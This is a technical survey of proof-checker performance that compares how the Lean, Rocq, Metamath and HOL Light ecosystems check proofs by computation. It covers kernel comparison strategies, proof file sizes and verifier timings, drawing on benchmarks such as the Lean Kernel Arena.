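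The proof object for 12 × 12 = 144 is refl 144, where refl is the reflexivity axiom. Its type is 144 = 144. The right side matches the theorem's, so the kernel only has to check whether 12 × 12 computes to 144. If the numbers are chains of successors and the definitions of + and × follow the Peano axioms, the evaluation takes the same 169 steps as the explicit proof from those axioms, but nobody has to write down or store the steps.

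The same method works for much larger programs. Suppose someone writes a function isPrime and proves once that n is prime whenever isPrime(n) returns true. The proof that 9,973 is prime then consists of this theorem, the number and refl true. The kernel runs isPrime on 9,973 and confirms that it returns true. This technique, **proof by reflection**, replaces a long deduction with a computation. Georges Gonthier's Rocq proof of the four colour theorem uses it to examine hundreds of map configurations.

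Lean's command `decide` builds proofs of this kind. Kyle Miller explained in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that the variant `decide +kernel` calls the kernel while the script is running and stores the result as a separate theorem. The kernel then doesn't repeat the computation when it checks the larger proof.

### How a kernel compares two expressions

The textbook way to compare two expressions is to evaluate both completely and see whether the results match. This can waste a lot of work. If F is an expensive function, there is no need to run it to see that F(20) equals F(20). Both kernels therefore alternate between evaluating a little and comparing, roughly as follows:

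1. If the two sides are identical, or the kernel has already found them equal, accept.
2. Evaluate each side just far enough to see its outermost part, its head, and leave the rest alone. At this stage, don't unfold definitions that can wait.
3. In Lean, if both sides are proofs, compare the propositions they prove. If these match, accept.
4. If both heads are constructors, such as "successor of" or "pair of", reject if the heads differ. If they agree, compare the parts.
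5. If both sides apply the same defined function, compare the arguments. If all of them match, accept.
6. Otherwise, unfold a definition on one or both sides and start again.

Evaluation, comparison and type checking depend on one another. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) rewrote Lean's kernel in Lean and used a computer search to find the functions that make its code mutually recursive. Of the four it found, one infers types, two evaluate expressions to head form, and one compares expressions.

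The third step uses **proof irrelevance**, the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. Lean's type theory includes this rule (Vaishnav 2025), which can save a lot of evaluation. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/irrelevance-before-evaluation"* compares the standard one-word proof of the proposition True with a proof that takes about n² steps to evaluate. A checker that applies proof irrelevance first accepts after a constant amount of work. Rocq applies the rule only to a special class of propositions, SProp, and otherwise compares proofs like any other expressions.

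An experimental Lean checker goes further by skipping one of the kernel's checks on proofs. When Lean compares f(a, h, b) with f(a′, h′, b′), where h and h′ are proofs, it normally still checks that h and h′ prove the same proposition. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, this check is unnecessary when both expressions are known to be well typed, because the propositions must match if a equals a′ and b equals b′.

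Checkers also need caches, because proof objects share their parts, much like Metamath Zero's nodes. In the app-lam test, each level of an expression uses the level below it twice, although the file stores that level only once. A checker that doesn't cache the types it infers doubles its work with each additional level. Even with a cache, substituting into ever longer functions can take time proportional to the square of the number of levels. In the Lean Kernel Arena in late November 2026, Lean's official kernel took 4.87 seconds on this test, and nano-lean, the fastest checker, took about 7 milliseconds.

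### When the order goes wrong

Steps 5 and 6 rely on the guess that comparing arguments before unfolding a function will be faster. It usually is, but sometimes it is far slower. Courant and Leroy show this with two small functions. The function exp2 computes 2ⁿ as a chain of successors, and zero ignores its argument and returns 0.

To compare exp2(15) with exp2(14 + 1), the kernel should compare the arguments. It quickly finds that 14 + 1 is 15 and never runs exp2. To compare zero(exp2(15)) with zero(exp2(16)), it should unfold zero, which leaves 0 on both sides. If it compares the arguments first, it computes numbers with 32,768 and 65,536 successors and finds that they differ. That difference is irrelevant because zero discards its argument, so the kernel must still unfold zero.

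Rocq always tries comparing the arguments first. In Courant and Leroy's measurements, it took 30 microseconds for the exp2 comparison and 0.14 seconds for the zero comparison, where both sides equal 0. The time for the zero comparison doubles each time the exponents increase by one, so with 35 and 36 in place of 15 and 16, it would take about 41 hours if memory didn't run out first.

The kernel also has to choose which side of a comparison to unfold. Suppose that even(n) calls odd(n − 1), odd(n) calls even(n − 1), and the task is to compare odd(999,999) with even(1,000,000). Unfolding the right side once makes both sides identical. If the kernel unfolds both sides each time, their arguments still differ by one, and this continues for almost a million rounds. Rocq decides between different functions by numerical priorities. Users can change these with the `Strategy` command, but this helps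 only if they know what went wrong.

No choice of order can make every comparison fast. Richard Statman proved in 1979 that the time needed can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^n), where n is the size of the expressions. This holds even for a much simpler type system than Rocq's or Lean's.

In Lean, a comparison may run forever. Carneiro gives an example, based on a construction by Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel, in which evaluating a proof never ends. A few lines of definitions can make the kernel loop on the statement that a certain expression equals 1. This doesn't make Lean unsound, because a kernel that never finishes hasn't accepted the proof. Lean's kernel has timeouts and depth limits, although they don't cover every part of it. Carneiro's version of the kernel stops after 1,000 nested calls of its four main functions, which was enough to check all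 of Mathlib.

### Trying several orders at once

In a 2026 paper at the programming languages conference POPL, Courant and Leroy propose a checker that avoids the guess. To compare F(a) with F(b), it starts three tasks: compare a with b, unfold F on the left, and unfold F on the right. It runs each task for a short time in turn. If a and b match, so do F(a) and F(b). If a and b don't match, F(a) and F(b) still might, because F might ignore its argument. Either of the other two tasks can show that F(a) and F(b) match or that they don't. As soon as one task gives a conclusive answer, the checker stops the others.

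The checker runs many tasks side by side. To avoid evaluating the same expression again in each task, it evaluates an expression only when some task needs its value, then shares the value with all the other tasks.

This checker was compared with the one in Rocq 8.15.2 on a 2.8 GHz Intel Core i7. Here "perfect" builds a binary tree of the given depth, and f4 is a function that does nothing but is defined through several layers of definitions.

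| Comparison | Rocq | New checker |
|---|---|---|
| exp2(15) and exp2(14 + 1) | 30 µs | 6,000 µs |
| zero(exp2(15)) and zero(exp2(16)) | 140,000 µs | 20 µs |
| (exp2(15), false) and (exp2(16), true) | 4 µs | 8 µs |
| (false, exp2(15)) and (true, exp2(16)) | 610,000 µs | 8 µs |
| Two descriptions of the same perfect tree of depth 15 | 18,000 µs | 90 µs |
| 30 nested calls of f4, the same on both sides | 20 µs | 150,000 µs |

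The two comparisons of pairs differ only in the order of the components. Rocq compares components from right to left, so it finds the difference between false and true immediately when they are on the right, but otherwise it computes two huge numbers first. The new checker works on both components at the same time.

The last row shows a case where the new checker performs poorly. Both sides are identical, and Rocq confirms this by repeatedly comparing arguments. The new checker also tries unfolding each f4, which creates a very large number of tasks. Courant and Leroy consider such examples pathological and expect them not to occur in practice.

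They also prove a limit on how long their method can take. If the shortest demonstration that two expressions are equal, or different, has s steps, and no function takes more than k arguments, the checker finishes in time proportional to at most (k + 1)²ˢ. No such bound exists for Rocq's method, because it can spend any amount of time on the wrong branch. The guarantee is weak, however, since with two arguments and ten steps the bound is already 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. They expect that dividing time better between the tasks would lower it.

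A Rocq proof of about 10,000 lines shows that the core algorithm's answers are correct whenever it finishes. Whether the checker would make Rocq faster overall is unknown, because it was timed only on a few small artificial examples and was not run on a real library. The timings are given to one significant digit.

### The same problem in 36 Lean checkers

The Lean Kernel Arena includes Lean tests based on several of these examples. The times below are virtual CPU times from late November 2026. The official kernel takes about 32 milliseconds on even the lightest of these tests, presumably to start up, so small differences mean little.

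The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/args-before-unfold"* uses a function, count, that takes about n² steps to return n unchanged. The checker must compare count(1000) with count(999 + 1), which takes on the order of 1,000 steps if it compares the arguments and a million if it evaluates both sides. In *Test "perf/discarded-argument"*, comparing the arguments is slower, because count(200) and count(201) are inside a function that ignores its argument. *Test "perf/refute-cheap-first"* contains the false claim that the pairs (false, count(200)) and (true, count(201)) are equal, which a checker must reject.

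| Test | Cheap approach | Official kernel | Fastest checker | Slowest to finish | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| args-before-unfold | Compare arguments first | 40.3 ms | 1.44 ms | 2.27 s | 3 checkers |
| discarded-argument | Unfold first | 169 ms | 0.52 ms | 11.0 s | 1 checker |
| refute-cheap-first | Compare left components first | 41.2 ms | 0.56 ms | 63.5 s | 1 checker |

The official kernel takes longer on discarded-argument than on args-before-unfold, even though the numbers in discarded-argument are five times smaller, as one would expect from a kernel that tries arguments first. The checker mini shows the opposite pattern, taking only 37 milliseconds on discarded-argument but running out of time on args-before-unfold. Several others, including nano-lean, are fast on both, so a checker doesn't have to sacrifice one case for the other. But the tests are public, and developers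 can tune their checkers to them.

The order of components also matters in Lean, though less than in Rocq. With the components swapped, the official kernel takes 180 milliseconds instead of 41. The time also depends on the kernel version. In an earlier round, from August 2026, the released kernel took 692 milliseconds on the arena's *Test "perf/refute-cheap-last"*, and the development version took 176.

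Other tests show much larger gaps. On proj-applied-struct, the official kernel takes 14.0 seconds and nano-lean takes 1.2 milliseconds, a factor of more than 11,000. But on unfold-before-literal, nano-lean takes about 2.6 seconds, while rpylean, a checker written in Python, takes 1.4 milliseconds. The checkers differ in what they try first, and the arena includes inputs that make almost every such choice slow. On Mathlib as a whole, nano-lean is only about 32 times as fast as the official kernel, so the extreme cases are evidently rare in a library that people have written and maintained.

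### Faster evaluation inside the kernel

A good order avoids unnecessary computation, but some proofs need a long computation. Rocq and Lean have both added faster ways to compute, and each one adds to the code that must be correct.

Rocq can compare expressions using a **virtual machine**, which translates them into compact instructions and executes those instead of rewriting the expressions step by step. Benjamin Grégoire and Leroy described this design in 2002. Rocq can also use **native compilation**, in which it turns the expressions into an OCaml program, compiles it with the ordinary OCaml compiler and loads the resulting machine code. Compilation takes time, so this helps only in long computations. Anyone who relies on the virtual machine has to trust its translator and interpreter. Native compilation also requires trust in the OCaml compiler, a large program that was not designed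 as part of a proof checker.

These methods speed up each step but can increase the number of steps. Courant and Leroy note that the 2002 design evaluates arguments whether or not they are needed, and unfolds definitions eagerly. This suits a program whose full result matters, such as a test for prime numbers. For zero(exp2(16)), however, it would compute all 65,536 successors and then discard them.

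Lean's kernel instead has built-in arithmetic. It stores natural numbers in compact binary form and calls a library for large-number arithmetic to multiply two known numbers. It evaluates 12 × 12, or the product of two ten-digit numbers, with one multiplication.

This speeds up only a fixed list of operations on natural numbers. Lean's kernel runs all other programs with its general evaluator, and Carneiro mentions that evaluator's inefficiency as one reason proofs by reflection are comparatively rare in Lean. Lean users can compile and run a program with `native_decide`, but Lean then records the result as an additional axiom. Lean Pool's rule against axioms beyond the standard three would exclude such a proof. Rocq adds no axiom when a proof uses its virtual machine, so the need to trust the virtual machine is less visible.

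Built-in arithmetic also has to agree with the definitions it replaces. The Lean Kernel Arena includes a test file with a false rule for recursion on natural numbers. A checker that accepts the rule will use the correct built-in arithmetic for known numbers and the false rule for variables. The two contradict each other, so anything can be proved from them. Every independent checker for Lean needs its own fast arithmetic, which must match the definitions.

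### Short proofs against predictable checking

The benefit of conversion is clearest in calculations. An explicit proof of the product of two 100-digit numbers takes nearly 40,000 steps, while the proof object in Lean only has to repeat the 200-digit result. Some computations that would be too long to write down become feasible. Conversion also shortens ordinary proofs by removing many small steps. If a group is defined as a set with certain operations, a proof can use those operations directly, without citing a theorem each time to unfold the definition.

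The drawback of checking by computation is that nobody can tell from a proof object how long it will take to check. In Metamath, a long check requires a long proof or very large expressions. In Lean, the arena's *Test "perf/church-numerals"* has 14,520 evaluation steps per side in 9.6 kilobytes, and a 65-kilobyte test file takes the official kernel 14.5 seconds to check. The author of a proof may not notice where the time goes. In a 2022 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Sébastien Michelland reported that the command `unfold` was extremely slow on a short example. Leonardo de Moura found that the command itself was fine and that the kernel was spending the time checking the proof `unfold` had produced.

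Rejecting a false proof can take longer than accepting a similar true one, because a failed shortcut doesn't show that the proof is false, and the kernel must continue checking. The official kernel accepts a test called loop-unfolded-once in 0.52 seconds but takes 14.2 seconds to reject its false counterpart. Nano-lean takes about 37 and 42 milliseconds respectively, so such a large difference is not inherent in the logic.

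People notice when conversion makes a proof slow and rewrite it, which probably explains why Mathlib contains few extreme cases. Such cases may be more common among proofs that no person has tried to speed up. A time limit keeps a check from running indefinitely, but after a timeout nobody knows whether the proof was wrong or merely slow. Checkers also differ in what they try first, so one may time out on a proof that another accepts in milliseconds.

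Courant and Leroy suggest another remedy. While their checker compares two expressions, it could record the less obvious decisions about which definitions to unfold. A simpler program could later follow this record without trying alternatives, so a proof checked many times would need the search only once. Metamath Zero already requires proofs to specify every unfolding. Such a record would make a Rocq or Lean proof easier to check, but longer.

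## How large proofs become when every step is written out

Lean's theorem `Nat.add_succ` states that n + suc m = suc (n + m). The statement and proof fit on two lines. The proof is one use of reflexivity, because both sides compute to the same expression. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a thread that Breitner (2026) started, James Hanson reported that the theorem takes 572 lines in Lean's export format.

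The format gives every part of an expression its own line, and lines refer to each other by number. Even the expression add n m takes five lines: add, n, m, add applied to n, and the result applied to m. The file must also include everything the theorem depends on, such as the natural numbers, equality, the general notation for +, and the pairs that Lean uses to define recursive functions. An export of a whole library includes each of these only once, however many theorems use it.

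The Lean kernel arena's November 2026 export of Mathlib, which uses Lean 4.36.0, is 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines long. Mathlib had 285,000 theorems in August 2026, so the export averages about 21 KB, or 393 lines, per theorem. For each of Mathlib's 2.33 million source lines, it averages about 2.5 KB, or 48 lines. These averages are somewhat too high because the library grew between the counts and the export, and because the file also contains definitions and the parts of Lean's own libraries that Mathlib uses.

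Metamath's set.mm is far smaller, although its proofs list every step. According to the Metamath Zero paper, in 2019 it was a 34 MB file with 590,000 lines and more than 23,000 proofs. That is about 1.5 KB per proof, including the statement and any comments, or 58 bytes per line. Compressed proofs explain part of the difference. Carneiro also wanted to test Metamath Zero on "less optimized" libraries, which suggests that set.mm's proofs are unusually economical. His binary version keeps all names in an index at the end of the file. The verifier reads this index only to report an error, so deleting it does not affect the check.

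### HOL Light: 14.3 million steps for 2,834 theorems

HOL Light normally discards its proofs, so measuring them requires changing the kernel. Blanqui (2024), in *Translating HOL-Light proofs to Coq*, gave every theorem a number and made each kernel rule write a record to disk. Each record contains the rule's name, the numbers of the theorems it used, and the resulting formula. HOL Light's base library, with 2,834 named theorems, produced 14.3 million records that took up 5.5 GB. Recording the proofs increased the library's loading time from 74 to 129 seconds.

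HOL Light takes about 5,000 steps per named theorem. The number is so high because its rules deal almost entirely with equality, and even "and" is defined in terms of it. The formula p ∧ q stands for the equation (λf. f(p)(q)) = (λf. f(⊤)(⊤)), where ⊤ means "true". To derive p from p ∧ q, a program applies both sides of this equation to the function that returns the first of its two arguments. Simplifying gives p = ⊤, and p follows. Each of these operations takes one or more steps, and so does renaming a bound variable.

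Blanqui first reduced the number of steps by recording the renaming of variables and the usual rules for "and", "or" and the other connectives as single steps. This left 8.5 million steps in 3 GB, and renaming accounted for half of the savings. Blanqui then removed detours and unused steps. For example, HOL Light sometimes proves s(u) = s(u) by combining s = s with u = u, when reflexivity would give the result directly. It also creates many theorems that nothing uses, often because a search command made them before it failed. Removing these detours and unused steps left 3.4 million steps, or 1,200 per named theorem.

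Most of the remaining steps still manipulate equations. According to *Export HOL-Light proofs to Dedukti, Lambdapi and Rocq*, the documentation of Blanqui's tool hol2dk, 20% of them apply equal functions to equal arguments, 17% use substitution, 16% use reflexivity, 12% replace a statement with an equal one, and 9% chain two equations.

HOL Light's analysis library, Multivariate, is much larger. In 2024 Blanqui counted 182 million proof steps in a 120 GB recording of it, and about 74 million of those steps were useful. By 2026 the recording had grown to 135 GB and took HOL Light two and a half hours to produce.

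### The same proofs in Dedukti, Lambdapi and Rocq

Blanqui translated these recordings into Rocq by way of Dedukti, a language and checker designed for proofs from many systems. Like Rocq, Dedukti represents proofs as typed expressions and compares types by computation. Its users choose a logic and describe it with a list of constants and rewrite rules. For example, a rule for implication in Färber's *Safe, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (2021) rewrites "proof of x → y" to "function from proofs of x to proofs of y".

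Dedukti's files include the type of every expression. Lambdapi, a proof assistant for the same logic, can infer many types, so its files omit them. Blanqui compared both with Rocq on the base library, using a machine with 32 processors.

| Language | Size | Time to write the files | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedukti | 1.3 GB | 9 min 39 s | 4 min 11 s |
| Lambdapi | 1.1 GB | 5 min 4 s | 51 min 10 s with 16 parallel jobs |
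| Rocq | 1.1 GB | 45 s, starting from the Lambdapi files | 31 min 35 s with 16 parallel jobs |

The Dedukti file is 18% larger than the Lambdapi files, but Dedukti checked it twelve times as fast. Having the types written out probably helped, though Blanqui did not measure how much. Lambdapi differs from Dedukti in other ways, since it is a full proof assistant rather than only a checker.

The way the files are organised also has a large effect on checking time. OCaml's *hol2dk* page for an early version of the tool reports that Rocq took six hours to check 1.9 GB of translated proofs. *Translating HOL-Light proofs to Coq* gives a time of about half an hour for the base library, and *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (Blanqui and Gontard, 2026) reports that this had fallen to ten minutes for 1 GB. Blanqui and Gontard reached ten minutes by dividing long proofs among several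 files, sharing more of the types, and running more jobs in parallel. They also let each proof load only the statements of the theorems it cites.

Connecting the translated theorems to Mathematical Components, so that Rocq users could combine them with existing results, increased the checking time again. Most files had previously taken less than a second to check, but every generated file now had to load parts of Mathematical Components, which took more than seven seconds. The total for the base library rose from 10 to 50 minutes.

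For Multivariate, the translation produced 91 GB of Rocq source files. Writing them took 69 minutes and checking them took 21 hours on 32 threads, or several days with Mathematical Components. Blanqui and Gontard's package contains only the definitions and statements, because the proofs are too large, but they provide a script to generate the proofs and check them again.

HOL Light took two and a half hours to run Multivariate's scripts, including every proof search and the recording of every step. Rocq took more than eight times as long to check the finished proofs.

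### Does a translated proof have to be slow?

Several earlier projects had the same problem. In 2007, Wiedijk's *Encoding the HOL Light logic in Coq* described a translation whose output grows in proportion to the time HOL Light takes to process the original proofs, though the constant of proportionality is large. Hol2dk's measured output grows even faster. Multivariate took about 38 times as long to record as the base library, but its Rocq files are 91 times as large.

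Chantal Keller and Benjamin Werner tried to keep the files small when they translated HOL Light proofs into Rocq in 2010. They stored a skeleton of each proof, which mainly lists the rules it uses, and a program they wrote and proved correct in Rocq reconstructed the formulas. When they wrote out repeated parts in full each time, they had to stop after the files reached 200 GB. When they stored each repeated part once, the 1,726 theorems of HOL Light's standard library took up 218 MB.

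Rocq took ten hours to check these files on a 2 GHz server. The sharing had created 195,317 intermediate lemmas, spread over many files, and each file had to load the statements from all the earlier ones. Rocq also spent time reading the skeletons and running the reconstruction program. It is hard to say how much checking time the smaller files added, because Blanqui's computer was much newer and Keller and Werner's code no longer runs without repairs.

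Kaliszyk and Krauss had more success in 2013 with a translation from HOL Light to Isabelle/HOL. According to *Scalable LCF-style proof translation*, their tool can, after some preprocessing, import large developments faster than HOL Light processes them. It could import Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, in a few hours. It helps that Isabelle's logic is close to HOL Light's and that its kernel can discard each step after checking it. The tool also leaves out steps that do not contribute to a theorem, an idea Blanqui later adopted. Rocq's 21 hours for Multivariate therefore seem to be due more to the translation and how Rocq handles it than to the time it generally takes to check explicit steps.

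Results for OpenTheory, the exchange format for the HOL family, show the same trend. OpenTheory's own checker verified its standard library in about five seconds. *Translating HOL to Dedukti* (2015) describes a translator that turned these proofs into Dedukti files three to four times as large, which took about four times as long to check. *ProofCloud* (2024) extended the translation to every package in the OpenTheory repository. There, moving from version 5 to version 6 of the OpenTheory format made the proof files about 7% smaller and checking about 5% faster.

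### Färber's test with one checker

The closest thing to a direct comparison between systems is Färber's test of Kontroli, a Dedukti checker he wrote in Rust. He ran Kontroli and the original Dedukti checker on the same computer, using proofs from three proof assistants translated into Dedukti's language. One of the three, Matita, is related to Rocq. He could not include Rocq itself because its translation relies on a form of rewriting that Kontroli does not support.

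A Dedukti file consists of commands, each of which introduces a constant or a rewrite rule. A theorem can take two commands, one for the statement and one for the proof.

| Material | Size | Commands | Average size of a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light, part of the standard library | 2.0 GB | 1,776,535 | 1.1 KB |
| Isabelle/HOL, up to the theory of lists | 2.5 GB | 116,927 | 21 KB |
| Matita, Fermat's little theorem | 2.0 MB | 478 | 4.2 KB |

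The HOL Light and Isabelle files are about the same size, but the Isabelle file has about one-fifteenth as many commands. Each of its thousand or so largest commands is bigger than any command in the HOL Light file. This is probably because an Isabelle proof term puts a whole proof into one expression, whereas translators for HOL Light usually give each step its own command. *Translating HOL to Dedukti* explains that dividing OpenTheory proofs into single steps made it easier to share repeated parts.

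Kontroli checked the Isabelle file in 306 seconds on one thread, or about 8 MB per second. Reading the file and other preparation took 87 seconds, and type checking, which Kontroli can divide among threads, took 219. Eight threads reduced the type checking to 33 seconds and the total to 120. More threads could not bring the total below the 87 seconds of preparation, and they would need more memory, since each thread may be working on a very large proof.

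Two threads made type checking 1.4 times as fast for the HOL Light file and 1.6 times as fast for Isabelle. Kontroli was faster than Dedukti, the original checker, on all three sets of proofs, though how much faster depends on the file. When the developers of hol2dk ran both on a 3 GB translation from HOL Light, Kontroli took 12 minutes 52 seconds and Dedukti took 14 minutes 5 seconds.

Färber's test uses the same hardware and checking program for every file. It cannot show which system has the more compact proofs, because the files cover different mathematics and come from different translators. The Isabelle file, for example, covers Isabelle/HOL only up to the theory of lists, yet it is almost half as large as the export of all of Mathlib.

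### Why bytes per theorem vary so much

Sizes per theorem range from 1.5 KB to 2.2 MB. The table's figures for HOL Light in 2026 use the documentation's counts of 5,687 theorems in the base library and 40,728 in Multivariate.

| Library | Year | Contents of the file | Size | Size per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set.mm | 2019 | Source text with compressed proofs | 34 MB | 1.5 KB |
| Mathlib | 2026 | Lean export file | 5.9 GB | 21 KB |
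| Isabelle/HOL, up to lists | 2021 | Dedukti text | 2.5 GB | about 43 KB, at two commands per theorem |
| HOL Light, standard library | 2010 | Proof skeletons for Rocq | 218 MB | 126 KB |
| HOL Light, base library | 2024 | Recording of every primitive step | 5.5 GB | 1.9 MB |
| HOL Light, base library | 2026 | Rocq source text | 1 GB | 176 KB |
| HOL Light, Multivariate | 2026 | Rocq source text | 91 GB | 2.2 MB |

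The three rows for HOL Light's basic library cover much the same mathematics, but their sizes per theorem differ by a factor of 15, partly because theorems were counted differently. The 2024 count was 2,834 named theorems, and the later count was 5,687 theorems. Using the lower count would raise the 2026 figure from 176 KB to 353 KB per theorem.

Text usually takes more space than a binary format because it repeats names, brackets and spaces. *Translating HOL to Dedukti* and *ProofCloud* therefore report sizes after compression with gzip, which removes much of this repetition. The other sizes in the table are for uncompressed files.

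Sharing repeated expressions has a larger effect, as Keller and Werner's abandoned 200 GB export shows, but the abbreviations for them take up 570 MB of the 1.3 GB in Blanqui's Dedukti file. Hol2dk does not compute the best possible sharing, because bound variables make this difficult, so a better algorithm might produce smaller files from the same proofs.

Unlike the other systems, Metamath lets two variables coincide unless a condition forbids it, so several cases can share one theorem. With five such variables, one Metamath theorem could replace 52 separate theorems. Carneiro notes that the saving is mostly theoretical, because few theorems in set.mm use it much.

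Some of the variation comes from the mathematics. HOL Light's base library and its analysis library, Multivariate, went through the same translation, but an average theorem in Multivariate takes up about 13 times as much space. Its proof is longer, at about 2,090 steps compared with 530 in the base library, and the formulas are larger, so each step takes about 1,070 bytes instead of 330.

Lean's export files are smaller than HOL Light's partly because Lean's kernel does calculations itself, by conversion, whereas a HOL Light recording has to include every step of them.

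### Leaving out what the checker can recover

A proof can be shortened by leaving out anything the checker can work out. For example, the rule ax-mp derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. A Metamath Zero proof that cites this rule supplies the formulas φ and ψ, the proofs of φ and φ → ψ, and the conclusion. Metamath leaves out the conclusion. Carneiro points out that the two proofs alone would be enough if the checker found the formulas by unification.

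For p → p, this would reduce the Metamath proof from 40 labels to five: ax-mp twice, ax-1 twice and ax-2 once. But the checker would then need a unification algorithm and would have to run it each time it checked the proof.

Storing more data in the proof file does not always save time either. An early version of Metamath Zero's verifier read from the file some data that it now calculates, including the set of variables in each expression, so it allocated less memory. Carneiro dropped the idea because it wasted space, and the time spent reading a larger file can cancel out the gain.

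At the other extreme, a checker could search for the whole proof. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* points out that the proof could then shrink to a single bit, indicating only that a proof exists. But the search might take far too long.

In **proof-carrying code**, the supplier of a program also sends a proof that the program is safe to run. George Necula and S. P. Rahul's proofs, which showed that machine code compiled from Java respects Java's types, were very large even though they contained little mathematics. As a compromise, they replaced the proof checker with a simple theorem prover and the proof with an **oracle**, a string of bits that guides the prover (Necula 2001, *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software*).

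When the prover reaches a goal to which four rules might apply, it reads two bits from the oracle and tries the rule they select. If only one rule could apply, it needs no bits. A proof with a hundred four-way choices takes 200 bits, or 25 bytes. Without the oracle, the prover might have to explore 4¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁶⁰. The receiver doesn't have to trust the oracle, because if the bits are wrong, the prover fails and the receiver rejects the program.

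Necula reports that the oracles were 15% of the size of the machine code, and that the full proofs were more than ten times as large as the oracles. One megabyte of code would therefore need an oracle of 150 KB instead of a proof of more than 1.5 MB. The method worked for Java programs of up to 100,000 lines. However, the receiver has to trust a theorem prover, which must find the applicable rules at every step and work out whatever the oracle omits.

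How well this would work for a mathematical library depends on how many theorems the prover has to choose from. Selecting one of the roughly 47,000 proofs and definitions in set.mm takes 16 bits, or fewer if the prover can first rule out most of the candidates. In type-safety proofs, there are probably far fewer options at each step.

Sarkar, Pientka and Crary's *Small proof witnesses for LF* extended the method to LF, a logical framework closely related to Dedukti's. Their version handles dependent types and functions as arguments, which Necula and Rahul's did not fully cover. It also saves repeated parts of a proof, so the oracle doesn't have to guide the prover through them again.

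## Time to re-check stored proofs in Metamath, Lean and Rocq

All Metamath verifiers read the same set.mm, and all independent Lean checkers can read the same export of Mathlib, so differences in time within either group come only from the programs. Comparing Metamath with Lean takes more care. There is very little to compare for Rocq.

### Six verifiers on set.mm

Bartlett timed six Metamath verifiers in September 2025, and again in October for *metamath-docker and profiling checkmm.cpp* (2025). Each figure is the average of ten runs. Bartlett does not name the processor.

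| Verifier | Language | September 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| metamath-knife | Rust | 0.64 s | 0.57 s |
| mmj2 | Java | 3.13 s | 3.15 s |
| metamath.exe | C | 3.93 s | 3.31 s |
| checkmm.cpp | C++ | 7.74 s | 5.16 s |
| checkmm.ts | TypeScript | 6.13 s | 5.98 s |
| mmverify.py | Python | 19.7 s | 14.9 s |

Between the two runs, Bartlett moved the programs from Alpine Linux to Ubuntu, which has a faster C standard library. This seems to be why mmverify.py became 25% faster. The October column is the better guide, since people rarely run verifiers on Alpine Linux.

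In October the slowest verifier took 26 times as long as the fastest. Part of that gap is due to mmverify.py being written in Python, but even without mmverify.py, the slowest verifier took ten times as long as the fastest.

In the two versions of checkmm, a small programming decision affected speed more than the choice of language. Eric Schmidt wrote the original in C++ in 2010, and Bartlett translated it into TypeScript in 2022. C++ programs usually run faster, but the TypeScript version ran in about half the time. The C++ program kept the names of theorems in a sorted structure, so finding one name among set.mm's roughly 47,000 proofs and definitions took about 16 string comparisons. The TypeScript program used a hash table, which usually finds the right entry at once. Profiling confirmed that the C++ program spent most of its time on these lookups. After Bartlett replaced the sorted structure,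 changed the Linux version and made a few smaller improvements, the C++ program was slightly faster than the TypeScript one.

Marlo Bruder had a similar problem with a new verifier in Rust, the language of metamath-knife. It took 30 seconds, while metamath.exe took about five on the same computer. In *Question about verifier speed* (Bruder 2025), Carneiro replied that 30 seconds was not unusual for a program written with little attention to memory management, and suspected that it was creating a great many small strings. Bruder's program did create a string each time it put the result of a substitution on the stack. Bruder then divided the work among several threads, which brought the time below four seconds but did not make the verifier more efficient.

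Comparisons of checking time can be misleading when programs use more than one thread. In October, mmj2 used seven seconds of processor time in a 3.1-second run, although it verifies proofs on a single thread. Carneiro thinks Java used the extra processor time to clean up unused memory in the background. Metamath-knife can verify on several threads, but it used only one in Bartlett's test, since its processor time equalled its elapsed time.

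### Where the time goes in a fast verifier

Metamath-knife grew out of smetamath, which Stefan O'Rear announced in *Yet another new proof verifier* (O'Rear 2016). In O'Rear's test on a MacBook Air with a 1.6 GHz Intel Core i5, smetamath verified set.mm on one thread in 1.24 seconds, using 5.8 billion instructions. Metamath.exe took 4.81 seconds and used 24.7 billion instructions.

Carneiro tried smetamath on a Windows computer with two cores and posted the time for each stage.

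| Stage | One thread | Four threads |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file and split it into statements | 153 ms | 84 ms |
| Check names | 36 ms | 37 ms |
| Check which variables and hypotheses apply to each statement | 308 ms | 152 ms |
| Verify the proofs | 562 ms | 227 ms |

On one thread, verifying the proofs took 53% of the time, so making that step instant would only about double the overall speed. Metamath Zero, which took under 200 milliseconds in 2019, also shortens the other stages by reading a file that a compiler has already parsed.

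At first, using four threads instead of one only reduced O'Rear's time from 1.24 to 0.73 seconds. One contributor's long section at the end of the file formed a single block, so three threads were idle while the fourth finished it. A week later O'Rear changed smetamath to start with the largest blocks. This and some other improvements cut the times to 1.01 seconds on one thread and 0.49 on four.

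Further gains were hard to find. O'Rear reported that almost any extra case in the main loop slowed the program, because its speed depended largely on how well the processor predicted the next instructions. O'Rear also had an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on every input, so it should cope with proofs that repeatedly double a formula. But it was faster than plain string comparison only when a step had about a million symbols.

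Smetamath can also keep its results in memory and recheck only what a change affects, which takes under 100 milliseconds for a small change. O'Rear considered saving the results to disk between sessions, but they took up 109 MB, and reading them back would have taken about as long as verifying the whole library again.

### How the Lean Kernel Arena measures time

Joachim Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026. It had five checkers by late February and 36 by late November. Each checker reads a JSON export file written by lean4export and accepts it, rejects it or declines to judge it. The measured time therefore includes reading the file, but not writing it or running the proof scripts.

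The tests consist of 150 valid files, 97 invalid ones and 30 corner cases for which either answer is acceptable. Breitner ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by their time on Mathlib, so a checker cannot reach the top by skipping checks that the tests cover.

Virtual CPU time is the instruction count converted to seconds at a fixed rate of six billion instructions per second. Instruction counts are very stable. They differed by less than 0.01% across O'Rear's 30 single-threaded runs of smetamath, and the total barely changed when four threads shared the work. Elapsed time depends on the processor, its temperature and whatever else the computer is doing.

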